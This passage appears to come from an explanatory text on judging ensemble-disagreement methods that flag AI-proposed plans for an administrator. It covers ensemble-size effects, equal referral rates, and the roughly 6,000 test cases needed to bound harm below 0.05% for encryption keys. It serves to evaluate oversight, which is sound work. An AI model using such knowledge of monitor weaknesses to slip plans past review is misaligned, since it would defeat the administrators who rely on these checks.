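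The third measure is sensitive to the number of networks, because a small group is more likely to be unanimous. In the tank example, there is a 59% chance that five networks all rely on daylight, but a hundred independent samples almost never all do. Each method should therefore use the same number of networks. Each should also send the same share of plans to an administrator, starting with those its networks disagree about most, because a method could otherwise look safe by referring nearly every plan.

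The company also needs a large test set. For the encryption keys, it can accept a risk of at most 0.05%. To be 95% confident that the error rate among plans that every network rates safe is below that limit, it would have to check about 6,000 independent plans of this kind and find none harmful. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of shift it had tested.
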